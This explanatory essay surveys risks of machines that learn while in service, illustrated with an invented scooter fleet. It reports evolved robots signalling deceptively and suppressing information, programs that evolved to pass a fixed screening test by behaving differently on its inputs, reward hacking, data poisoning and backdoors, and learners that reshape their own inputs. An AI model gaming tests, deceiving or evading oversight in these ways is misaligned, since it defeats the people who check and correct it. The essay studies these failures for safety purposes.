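Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated 100 colonies of ten robots over 500 generations. An arena held a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. At most eight robots could fit at the food. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Its driving and its use of the light depended on 30 numbers, which started out random and evolved over the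 generations.

The team tested colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times, and also ran control colonies whose blue lights were disabled.

In three of the four combinations, the lights helped colonies gather more points than the controls. When identical robots lived together and selection acted on whole colonies, 12 of the 20 runs produced robots that lit up near the food and attracted the others. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison. This system was less effective, but it persisted because changing either the signal or the response alone would have temporarily reduced performance.

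When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them. Robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs the others were still attracted to blue light.

Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. Early on, robots flashed at random, and since many of them gathered at the food, most of the blue light was there. Robots that drove towards blue light scored better, so that response spread. Once it was common, a robot that shone elsewhere drew competitors away from the food and gained points. The evolution took place in simulation, but the final controllers produced the same behaviour in real robots.

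The team calls these signals "deceptive" to describe their effect on other robots. A controller with 30 numbers has no intention to deceive. That is little reassurance to an operator, because it means the software contains nothing suspicious to look for.

A follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), found that robots also evolved to withhold information. The blue light revealed the most about the food's location in generation 16. After that, robots lit up less and less near the food, and in the last ten generations 61.5% never did so there, though 11.2% still lit up for more than half the time they were at the food. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by revealing its position. This supports the doubt about the scooters' constant 5%, because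 an advantage can shrink as the behaviour behind it spreads. The result may be a lasting mixture of behaviours.

How people award the score can determine which behaviour evolves. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an experiment in which groups of ten small robots pushed tokens to a wall. A robot could push a small token alone and earn one point for itself, but a large token needed at least two robots and earned one point for each of the ten. Two robots pushing a large token together therefore earned the group ten points, while pushing a small token each would have earned it two. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that groups of unrelated robots nevertheless evolved to push the small tokens, while related robots cooperated on the large ones even though this lowered their own scores.

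A fleet whose vehicles all run the same policy resembles the related robots. The invented company instead gives each scooter its own variant and score, which makes its fleet resemble the unrelated ones. The scooters share a limited number of customers, so a variant can score well by taking hires from its neighbours without bringing in new hires.

Even an A/B test can go wrong in this way. Suppose every scooter earns 20 euros a day, and version B parks closer to busy doorways. During the test, the 500 scooters with B each take one euro's worth of daily hires from the 500 with A. The company sees 21 euros for B and 19 for A, an apparent gain of more than 10%, and promotes B. Once every scooter runs B, there are no A scooters left to take hires from, so income returns to 20 euros, and the doorways are crowded. Comparing whole districts or cities, with one version in each, would have shown that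 B earned nothing extra.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

In the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers usually had a clear goal and wrote a sensible score for it, but the score then rose for reasons they had not thought of. In 1997, for example, a researcher named Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft when it lands on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums that hold the cable, and it scored well if it stopped the simulated aircraft with little stress on the aircraft and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced a force so large that the simulator could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress.

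A second case shows how a test that screens new variants before release can fail. Ofria studied small computer programs that copied themselves, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program changed, his system paused, measured the new version's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a time, then began to rise again.

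Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs. The surviving programs passed by not copying when they received those inputs, and they copied quickly everywhere else. He changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as normal operation. Programs then survived that performed the task that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved the problem by following each line of descent during normal operation and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

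Each version had to pass the test before it could spread, so selection favoured versions that passed. The same could happen to a fleet whose evolved policies went through a fixed set of simulated streets before release. The test would remove policies that behaved badly on those streets and leave those that behaved badly only elsewhere. Repeated selection against a fixed test would be enough to produce this result, even if no policy recognised that it was in a test.

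In a third case, researchers evolved controllers for a robot arm that moved a small box around a table, then disabled the gripper so it could not open. They expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Some evolved controllers instead struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, and the gripper then held it firmly.

These accounts show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they happen. The organisers asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 and printed 32. Researchers had no reason to submit ordinary runs, in which the score rose and the machine did what people wanted. Many of the faults were also easy to fix once somebody had watched the result. Lehman and colleagues do think that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

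### Why evolution has stayed out of safety-critical machines

When a simulated creature exploits a flaw in its scoring, a researcher can fix the score and start again, losing only time. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, argues that this habit of repair explains much of the difference between laboratory experiments and use on the street. Experimenters keep their test environments so bare that a robot can't break anything valuable, and they rarely publish the failures that came before a working set-up. Lehman applies five known AI safety problems to an evolved robot that cleans an office. The right-hand column extends them to the invented scooters.

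| Problem | Cleaning robot | Invented scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful side effects | It reaches its destination but knocks over a vase | They win hires but obstruct the pavement |
| Reward hacking (a high score without the intended result) | It makes new messes and gains points for cleaning them | They avoid collection costs by parking out of sight |
| Oversight that is too expensive to use all the time | A quick glance at the room rewards dirt hidden under the rug | Counting hires is cheap, and inspecting pavements is not |
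| Unsafe exploration | It has to break a vase before the penalty can affect its score | A variant passes too fast and hits somebody before its score falls |
| Distribution shift | It meets situations that were absent from its training | Speeds selected in summer remain in use on ice |

Unsafe exploration would be a problem for a fleet even if the company's scoring rule were perfect. A slightly altered copy of a safe controller may be unsafe. Lehman notes that for some kinds of robot, most random changes produce useless or even damaging behaviour.

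Selection removes variants that score badly. In a simulator their failures harm no one, but on a street they can endanger people before the variants are removed. If the scooter server replaced a fifth of the fleet every night and only 1 in 100 altered copies passed pedestrians dangerously, it would send out two dangerous scooters a night, or 188 over 94 nights.

Lehman doubts that anyone can solve this without some human oversight. A system can detect danger if it has an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that could go wrong, or an overseer who steps in before an unsafe action. Each requires extensive knowledge of the setting or a person's time. He proposes research on smaller, better-chosen changes, on learned models that block unsafe actions, and on handing control to a known safe policy when conditions look unfamiliar. People could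 also choose the parents, but they tire of it quickly.

Some engineers avoid the danger by finishing the evolution before the machine goes to work. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose makers evolved a large collection of gaits in simulation. When the real robot broke a leg, it tried gaits from the collection and in under two minutes found one that worked. The evolution all took place in simulation, where it could hurt nobody, although a simulator can miss dangers that exist on a real street.

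Some robots that learn in service now have the oversight that Lehman asked for, but they don't evolve. AgiBot and Physical Intelligence both use people's corrections to improve a single policy, so every robot benefits from each correction. A correction would do less good in an evolving fleet. It could save a pedestrian and lower one variant's score, while hundreds of other variants continued untested on the same streets.

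## What goes wrong when a machine learns without correct answers to check against?

AgiBot and Physical Intelligence rely on people's corrections, but a fleet of vehicles records far more data than people could check, so an operator has a reason to let it learn from unchecked data. The training program then needs a substitute for the correct answer, usually the model's own confidence. This often works for a while, since confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones. But training can raise confidence without improving the predictions, and the operator can't tell the difference from unlabelled data.

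### A detector that labels its own training images

In self-training, a model's confident outputs serve as its training labels. Researchers call these pseudo-labels. For a pedestrian detector, one round goes like this:

1. The detector goes through new street images and gives each possible person a confidence, such as 95%.
2. A program keeps the detections above a threshold, perhaps 90%, and treats the rest of each image as background.
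3. A training program retrains the detector as if these labels were correct.
4. The retrained detector labels the next batch of images.

If the detector misses a person, that person gets no label, and the detector is then retrained to treat them as background. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026), a paper on tracking objects in video, reports that missing labels make the tracker worse for this reason. False alarms are less of a problem. In *Learning 3D Perception from Others' Predictions* (2024), where one car learns from another car's detections, filters could remove false alarms, but missed objects were much harder to recover.

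The errors can also reinforce themselves. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors used in new surroundings, describes how a biased model selects its most confident predictions and learns to repeat them, which makes it more confident, so it accepts more predictions of the same kind. The shuttle built by Zhu and colleagues avoided part of this loop by taking its labels from a larger model, though it would still have copied that model's missed detections.

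Suppose the invented scooters' detector misses 10% of people with umbrellas, and each round of self-training raises that rate by a fifth. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic:

miss rate after t rounds = 10% × 1.2^t

| Round | Miss rate | Expected misses among 200 people with umbrellas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 20 |
| 1 | 12.0% | 24 |
| 2 | 14.4% | 29 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 35 |
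| 4 | 20.7% | 41 |
| 5 | 24.9% | 50 |

If the company tested each new detector only against the pseudo-labels, it would see no problem, because the labels leave out the same people the detector misses. To reveal the problem, staff could find 200 people with umbrellas in street images, without seeing the detector's output, and then count how many the detector had missed. After five rounds they would expect about 50 misses, which would put the true miss rate between roughly 19% and 31%, well above the original 10%.

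The same sample would probably not reveal the first round's increase, because 24 misses instead of 20 could easily be due to chance. Staff would need about 3,800 people with umbrellas before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%.

The staff would also have to look for umbrellas specifically. If 1 pedestrian in 20 carries one, the rise from 10% to 25% in that group's miss rate adds less than one percentage point to the miss rate for all pedestrians. *LFA* (2026), a method for spotting a detector's errors during automated driving, trains on individual misses because average precision can hide them.

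Human labels have gaps too, but the gaps can be small. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a search for pedestrians missing from labels that people had already validated. The search found two, equal to about 0.5% of the 379 pedestrians in the labels.

*SemiSAM-O1* (2026), a study of medical images, suggests that the miss rate might level off rather than keep growing. The pseudo-labels improved quickly in the early rounds, as the method corrected obvious errors, and then stayed at 76.4% to 76.7% on a measure of overlap with the correct outlines. The remaining errors were systematic, and the labels carried them from round to round even though the team restarted the model each time. Physical Intelligence also restarts its training, but it uses people's judgements as an outside check.

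Even accurate pseudo-labels may do little to improve a model. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), too many of the labels that passed the confidence threshold were for clear skies and too few were for mixed cloud. Training on them was not consistently better than training on the labelled images for the same number of steps. A street detector might likewise collect thousands of labels for people in plain view and very few for people under umbrellas.

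### Learning to be certain

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with only the incoming data to go on. Its best-known form lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that the model gives to category c, and Σ sums over all categories. If a detector gives 80% to "person" and 20% to "background", H is about 0.50. At 99% and 1%, H is about 0.06. H would be just as low if the detector gave 99% to "background" while a person stood in front of the camera, because the formula has no term for the correct answer.

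Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, turned this formula into a method that runs on each batch of images:

1. The model re-estimates the average and spread of its internal signals from the new images.
2. It makes its predictions, and a program calculates their entropy.
3. The program slightly moves a small set of parameters, less than 1% of the total, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
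4. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

On a standard set of small photographs with added noise, blur and other faults, the frozen model got 40.8% wrong. The first step alone cut this to 17.3%, and the full method cut it to 14.3%. But when Wang and colleagues took a model trained on handwritten digits and adapted it to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

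A model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two ways this happens. In the first, the model enlarges its internal scores. If "person" scores 2 and "background" scores 1, the usual conversion gives a 73% probability of a person. Multiplying both scores by five raises the probability to 99.3% but doesn't change the model's choice. In the second, every prediction shifts towards one category, which can destroy accuracy. A detector that labelled every part of every image as background, with complete certainty, would have zero entropy. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes this failure in image classifiers.

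A model may therefore look most certain after it has failed. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) treats very low entropy as a warning sign and responds by restoring the model's original parameters.

The early gains don't depend much on correct guesses. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) removed every image that the model had initially classified correctly, then ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when they removed nothing.

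They then followed the model's internal representations of images for 50,000 steps. At first, the new images formed tighter groups that stayed close to the matching training images, and accuracy rose. Later the groups kept tightening but drifted away from the training images, and accuracy fell. In this phase, the change in distance from the training images had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy. An operator with only unlabelled images would see the groups tighten in both phases, and the turning point came at a different time for each kind of data.

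### The cost of leaving a model alone

A frozen model avoids these errors but gets worse when streets, weather or sensors change, as happened when Zhu and colleagues tried their detector on a new collection of street images. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a set of safety tests for the vision-language-action models that control robots, found that all of its representative models became less safe when the layout of a scene changed and when visual conditions worsened.

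Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, measured both sides. They ran six driving models on recorded street scenes, added severe camera noise, and counted how often the planned paths would have led to a collision. For one model, UniAD, the results were:

| Condition | Collision rate | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
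| Clean images, frozen model | 0.29% | 0.94 m |
| Noisy images, frozen model | 0.95% | 1.38 m |
| Noisy images, adapting model | 0.72% | 1.25 m |

Adaptation undid about a third of the increase in collisions: (0.95 − 0.72) / (0.95 − 0.29) = 35%. The average over the six models was 30%. With position errors, heading errors and motion blur combined, adaptation cut UniAD's collision rate from 1.30% to 0.32%. This is a strong reason not to assume that a frozen model is the safe choice.

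Besides lowering entropy, the method compares where the model predicted the car would go with where it actually went. It limits how far each parameter can move from a running average, and keeps a change only if the new values would have predicted the car's movement better. This gives the model a partial outside check, though the car's movement may give no information about a pedestrian the model missed.

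Removing parts of the method showed how easily the adaptation could go wrong. Without the entropy term, UniAD's path error fell to 1.29 m, but its collision rate rose to 0.99%, slightly higher than the frozen model's under the same noise. A company that watched only path error would have called this an improvement. Without the test that decides whether to keep a change, the collision rate was 0.96%. In one short stretch of driving, another model with none of the stabilising parts had a larger path error than its frozen version.

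These results come from favourable conditions. Fang and colleagues reset the parameters at the start of each scene, so errors had little time to build up. They used data-centre processors, and the model did not control the recorded car. In service, a model would compare its predictions with movements it had caused, so the check would be less independent. The team also tried the method in a driving simulator. In the case they describe in detail, the frozen model had a sideswipe collision and the adapting one finished the route.

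In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella used unlabelled recordings more cautiously. They left the driving model unchanged and retrained only a separate monitor that predicts its failures. In simulation, this greatly reduced false alarms, and the monitor could still predict failures several seconds ahead. They warn that a retrained monitor needs to be tested again before use.

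### Adaptation that never stops

A vehicle in daily use would keep adapting for much longer than one scene. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tests this with 7.5 million images per run, in which one kind of image fault gradually gives way to another. A camera taking ten images a second would produce that many in about nine days. The models had to sort the images into 1,000 categories. At the easiest of three levels, a frozen model got 34.1% right, while a model adapting with Tent averaged 3.9%.

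The team says a model has collapsed when adapting makes it less accurate than the frozen one. All but one of the published methods they tested collapsed in at least one experiment, including some designed to prevent it. One method, ETA, ignores uncertain and repetitive predictions. Its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. It had shown no sign of collapse on an older, shorter test.

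The remedy in *RDumb* is to put the original parameters back every 1,000 steps. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, instead reset when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories, and sometimes restore only part of the model. Both teams tried their resets on ETA:

| Accuracy test | Frozen | ETA | ETA with resets |
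|---|---|---|---|
| Medium level, older model type (Press and colleagues, 2023) | 17.3% | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| Average of three levels, newer model type (Lim and colleagues) | 37.2% | 26.7% | 45.6% |

Adaptation clearly helped as long as something interrupted it. Short trials can end before a collapse appears. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in any of three methods over 256 batches, but each run in the 2023 experiment contained about 117,000 batches.

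### Lost skills and lost ability to learn

A model can lose old skills when it is trained on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This can happen even when the data include correct answers, as it did when Li, Mao and colleagues retrained planners on expert driving. Without correct answers, the loss is harder to notice. For example, a detector that adapts to snow for three months may get worse at detection on dry streets, but its data will include no dry streets until spring.

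One remedy, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the parameters that mattered most for earlier skills. Training then minimises:

total error = error on new data + λ × Σ F × (θ − θ(old))²

F estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and two parameters with F values of 50 and 1 each move by 0.1. The first adds a penalty of 0.5 and the second only 0.01, so training will mostly change the second.

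Lim and colleagues compared adaptation with and without a penalty of this kind by taking models through the same four styles of image 20 times. ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the last. EATA, which adds the penalty to ETA, went from 41.6% to 41.3%. The penalty also has drawbacks. In the 2023 tests, EATA adapted more slowly than ETA, and with one newer type of model it scored 8.6% at the hardest level, against 22.0% for the frozen version.

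A separate problem is loss of plasticity, where a model becomes unable to learn anything new. When the slope of the error in the correction formula is close to zero, the parameters barely change, whatever the camera sees. Entropy minimisation can cause this by itself. For a choice between two categories, the slope of the entropy with respect to the difference between their scores is about 29 times smaller at 99.9% certainty than at 90%. Entropy minimisation therefore barely changes the parameters when the model is nearly certain of a wrong answer.

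ETA's decline over 20 visits might partly reflect lost plasticity, because the model had to readjust on each visit. The experiment can't separate this from forgetting, and Lim and colleagues suggest that early collapse caused the decline. In another of their tests, with four kinds of image fault, ETA improved from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the twentieth, so long adaptation evidently doesn't always make a model unable to learn.

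### Data that somebody has tampered with

A machine that learns from the street also learns from whatever people put in front of its sensors. In data poisoning, somebody plants training examples to change what a model does. This can create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only in the presence of a chosen trigger, such as a particular object. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that robot models are exposed to such attacks because their demonstrations come from many sources, some of them unvetted.

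A small amount of harmful data may be enough to make a model misbehave beyond the task it was trained on. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) further trained a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words, on narrow sets of harmful examples, and its harmful behaviour spread to unrelated tasks. The effect was substantial even when only 10% of the training mixture was harmful. At the strongest training setting, the model's misalignment score was about 71 in tests with images and 41 with text alone, so a text-only check would have missed much of the misalignment.

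Supplying 10% of everything a large fleet records would be hard for anyone, but supplying 10% of what the training program keeps might be much easier. If the invented scooters recorded a million images a day and the program selected the 1,000 most unusual for training, 100 staged scenes would be enough to reach 10%.

### Safety after further training

Companies often fine-tune a released model, training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular job. This can weaken safety even if nobody tampers with the data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two language models on ordinary material, including mathematics problems and code. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded more often, and tampering with the data made the effect worse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes this kind of safety loss to many small parameter changes that add up in an unsafe direction.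 Filters for harmful content may miss the examples responsible because each one looks harmless.

The damage varies greatly between models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned language models with the originals and found that most had a lower overall score. General ability fell the most on average, by more than 9 percentage points in both model families. Safety changed unevenly and did not collapse in every model.

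Further training can also make a model safer. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on safety examples raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests to locate something in an image from 9.7% to 96.5% on one test set. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) continuously estimate the safety risk during fine-tuning and use the estimate to restrict parameter changes. Their language models stayed safe and competitive at their new tasks. The researchers therefore argue that fine-tuning does not have to make a model less safe.

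This evidence is only indirect for vision-language-action models. Refusing a harmful request in words is a different skill from keeping a robot's arm away from somebody's hand, and none of these fine-tuning experiments measured physical behaviour. AgiBot and Physical Intelligence improved success rates and speed, but neither measure would show whether a robot that folds shirts faster after an update also passes closer to the people beside it. To detect that, a team would have to run the same physical safety tests before and after each update, and AgiBot's pace of updating would leave very little time for them.

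## What happens when a fleet changes the streets it learns from?

A fleet can distort its own training data even if nobody tampers with them and every label is correct. Its vehicles affect how other people travel, and then record the result. Suppose the invented hire company adds a forecasting model to its scooter fleet:

1. The model predicts how many hires the railway station will produce tomorrow, and the company parks that many scooters there.
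2. Commuters find a scooter every morning, and some of them stop taking the bus.
3. The station produces more hires than before.
4. A training program retrains the model on the new figures, and the company sends more scooters.

An engineer who checked these figures would find no errors, because the hires really happened. In this respect the problem differs from that of a detector that learns from its own faulty labels. But the figures no longer show how many commuters would have wanted a scooter if the company had put fewer there.

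### Retraining on data the last model caused

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such a loop settles down. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and traffic forecasts are among their examples. In their model, training fits each new version to data that the previous version helped to cause:

θ(next) = the parameters with the lowest average error on data produced while θ(now) is in use

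They proved that repeated retraining settles if

sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. Smoothness limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the parameters or the data change, and a higher number allows more abrupt changes. If the error is pictured as a bowl with the best parameters at the bottom, strong convexity measures how curved the bowl is at its flattest. The flatter the bowl, the further a small change in the data can move its lowest point.

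If the scooter forecast minimises squared error, smoothness and strong convexity both equal 2 and cancel out, so only sensitivity matters. Suppose the station would produce 40 hires a day anyway, and each scooter parked there attracts another half a hire on average:

hires = 40 + 0.5 × scooters

The sensitivity is then 0.5. The table compares this with a sensitivity of 1.1, starting from a forecast of 40 in both cases.

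| Retraining round | Forecast, sensitivity 0.5 | Forecast, sensitivity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 60 | 84 |
| 2 | 70 | 132 |
| 3 | 75 | 186 |
| 4 | 77.5 | 244 |

In the first case, the forecast approaches 80, halving the remaining gap each round. In the second, it keeps growing and exceeds the company's entire fleet of 1,000 scooters by round 13. In reality, the growth would stop earlier, when the station ran out of commuters.

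Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a high prediction always causes a low outcome and vice versa, so the predictions never settle. Something similar could happen if a model predicted a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers avoided the bridge, the next model learned that it was clear, and everybody then drove back to it.

A forecast that has settled is not necessarily good for anyone. At 80 scooters, the forecast is exactly right every morning and retraining leaves it unchanged, but the scooters may block the station entrance. The company could not detect this from its forecasting error.

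A stable model may not have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin that becomes slightly more likely to land heads when the model predicts a higher chance of heads. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. A model that predicts 83% is wrong, since the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable.

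The theorem is hard to apply directly to a driving policy. It assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people on a street remember what the vehicles did last month. It also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore describes how the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

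Retraining can settle even when the model's influence is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model, like the 40 hires the station would produce anyway. He proves that retraining then converges on the direction of this stable part, however strong the model's influence, if training includes a suitable form of regularisation (a restraint on the parameters). For a forecast covering many stations, this would roughly mean getting their relative demand right, but not necessarily the totals.

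### When a learner changes its inputs instead of predicting better

The coin example suggests that a learner could improve its score by making its surroundings easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learners start to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the collision it predicted by making drivers brake. The researchers call an incentive hidden if the learner could improve its score by changing its inputs but behaves as if it could not.

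In their first test, a learner repeatedly guessed two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number lowers this to about 1.25.

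Ordinary learners did not learn to use this opportunity. Their training program corrected them after each round using only that round's error, and a guess of 0.5 increased that error. The benefit came a round later, and the training program did not connect it to the earlier guess.

The result changed when the team added population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the highest-scoring fifth. It also randomly alters settings such as the step size. Large populations often learned to make the higher guess, although the error measure was the same as before. More frequent copying made this more likely. A learner that had already changed its surroundings had a lower error when the program compared scores, so the program copied it.

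The nightly copying of high-scoring policies in the evolutionary fleet described earlier works in much the same way. Suppose a policy makes a scooter earn less today by blocking a rival company's parking place, but brings it more hires tomorrow. Learning from today's income alone would discourage this. But if the scooter keeps the policy for a week, the server may copy it because of the scooter's higher income.

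In a second test, based on rewards, one action always earned half a point more than the other in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. The team set the learners to count only the current reward, so they should have chosen the immediate gain. Ordinary learners again did, but many learners in large populations did not.

Another learning method, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without copying between learners. In those runs it gave up the immediate gain about 80% to 90% of the time. The method usually repeated its last action, so an action that helped the next round often coincided with the benefit from the previous round, and the method credited that benefit to the current action. This led to a better long-run score in this test, but a company can't assume that a scooter will leave its surroundings alone just because its learning program counts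 only today's income.

The third experiment simulated a news service in which showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Because these effects were built in, some change happened even without population-based training. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training increased the change only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so tests on a weak prototype might not reveal the problem.

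Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with context swapping, which moves learners between separate copies of the environment. When a learner changes its surroundings, the next learner there gets the benefit, so the first has less of an advantage when the program compares scores. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although it still occurred up to 20% of the time with ten learners and copying after every round. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

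The scooter company could try something similar by moving each policy to a different district every night. But the method assumes that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, and customers ride between districts.

### Cars that would rather sit in traffic than pay to park

Vehicles can change a city's traffic without learning anything. Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, asked what driverless cars in downtown San Francisco would do while waiting for their owners if each chose the cheapest option. A car could park as it does now, drive to free street parking elsewhere, go home, or cruise (drive around until its owner needs it).

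Cruising costs less per hour at lower speeds. An electric car costs $1.98 an hour to run at 14 km/h, the average afternoon rush-hour speed on the city's monitored downtown streets, and $0.48 an hour at 2 km/h, even though each kilometre costs more at the lower speed. Paid parking averaged $2.94 an hour, so for a car with no trip to make, sitting in a traffic jam would be cheaper than parking.

Millard-Ball used a traffic simulator to find out whether cruising cars could create the jam themselves. He added up to 7,500 of them and gave each the same rule for junctions:

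1. Turn onto the street with the slowest traffic. If there is a tie, choose the one with more cars.
2. Avoid dead ends, U-turns and tightly packed streets where at least ten cars are all standing still.
3. Once in a hundred junctions, on average, choose at random.

Cars looking for slow streets gathered on a small part of the street network without communicating with one another. When there were 4,000 of them, equal to less than 15% of the cars parked downtown at the busiest time, cruising speeds fell below 2 km/h. Cars that turned at random also slowed each other down, but drove about 5 km/h faster than those looking for slow streets.

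He then worked out the cheapest option for each of 86,453 weekday car trips, assuming that cruising cars could get their speed down to 2 km/h:

| Cheapest option for an electric car | Share of trips | Average cost per hour | Extra driving per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park as before (already free) | 39.4% | $0.00 | 0 km |
| Free space on a street elsewhere | 12.7% | $0.22 | 10.3 km |
| Return home | 7.9% | $0.20 | 5.0 km |
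| Cruise | 39.9% | $0.48 | 2.7 km |

The average cost of waiting fell from $4.66 to $0.48 per trip. Using earlier research on how drivers respond to parking prices, Millard-Ball estimated that this would increase the number of car trips by 98%. He added 8% for the extra driving while cars wait, for a total increase of 106% in vehicle travel. If the new trips also involved extra driving, the total would be about 113%.

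The increase in vehicle travel ranged from 62% to 152% under other assumptions, depending mostly on how strongly people respond to cheaper parking. Slow cruising had little effect on the increase. If cars had to cruise at 14 km/h, only 6% would cruise and most of the others would drive to free parking spaces, but vehicle travel would still rise by 112%. The near-standstill on some streets, however, does depend on cars looking for slow traffic.

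Millard-Ball assumes that most driverless cars are privately owned and that the city and its car parks do not change their prices or rules in response. His simulation contained only the cruising cars, with no buses, pedestrians or ordinary traffic. He therefore presents his figures as an illustration of the likely size and direction of the effect, not as a prediction.

Owners might also object to waiting for their cars. In *Beware of cars with minds of their own*, a 2019 TechCentral column, Leonid Bershidsky wondered how a car stuck in such slow traffic would reach its owner on time. At 2 km/h, it would take 15 minutes to travel 500 metres. The rule against entering packed streets deals with only part of this problem.

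A company with many cars on the same streets would have another reason to avoid cruising, because its empty cars would delay its own passengers, while a private owner loses very little when an empty car delays other people. Fakhrmoosavi et al. (2023) describe an earlier model of ride-sharing in San Francisco with conventional cars, in which making vehicles park between trips raised passenger demand by 5.3% and revenue by 22%. Millard-Ball agrees that shared fleets would reduce the problem, but he expects their idle cars to cruise or look for free spaces too.

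Every car in the simulation followed a fixed rule, so a fleet of frozen models could produce the same jam. But a system trained to minimise waiting costs might learn that rule without anyone writing it, as with the copied scooter policies.

A ban on cruising would be hard to enforce because a cruising car looks much like one on a legitimate errand. Millard-Ball instead proposes charging vehicles for time on public streets, whether moving or parked, with a separate charge for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising $0.48, an hourly charge of $3.52 on cruising cars would make cruising cost as much as parking.

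### Vehicles that have learned different habits

The cruising cars create a jam because they all follow the same rule. Vehicles from different fleets can have the opposite problem, where each behaves sensibly alone but their habits clash. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with two language models acting as drivers. They trained one on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to move left.

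In each simulated scene, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A third model described the scene in writing, and each driver model chose an action such as changing lanes. The two driver models with extra training blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without it.

Hammond and colleagues note that such a simple experiment may not reflect real cases with complex sensors and continuous control. The comparison would also have been stronger with pairs of models trained on the same country's rules, because the extra training might have caused some failures by itself. Even so, the experiment shows why testing each vehicle alone is not enough. In a scooter fleet with 1,000 variants, one might move aside to the left and another to the right, and both could pass every test until they met on a narrow pavement.

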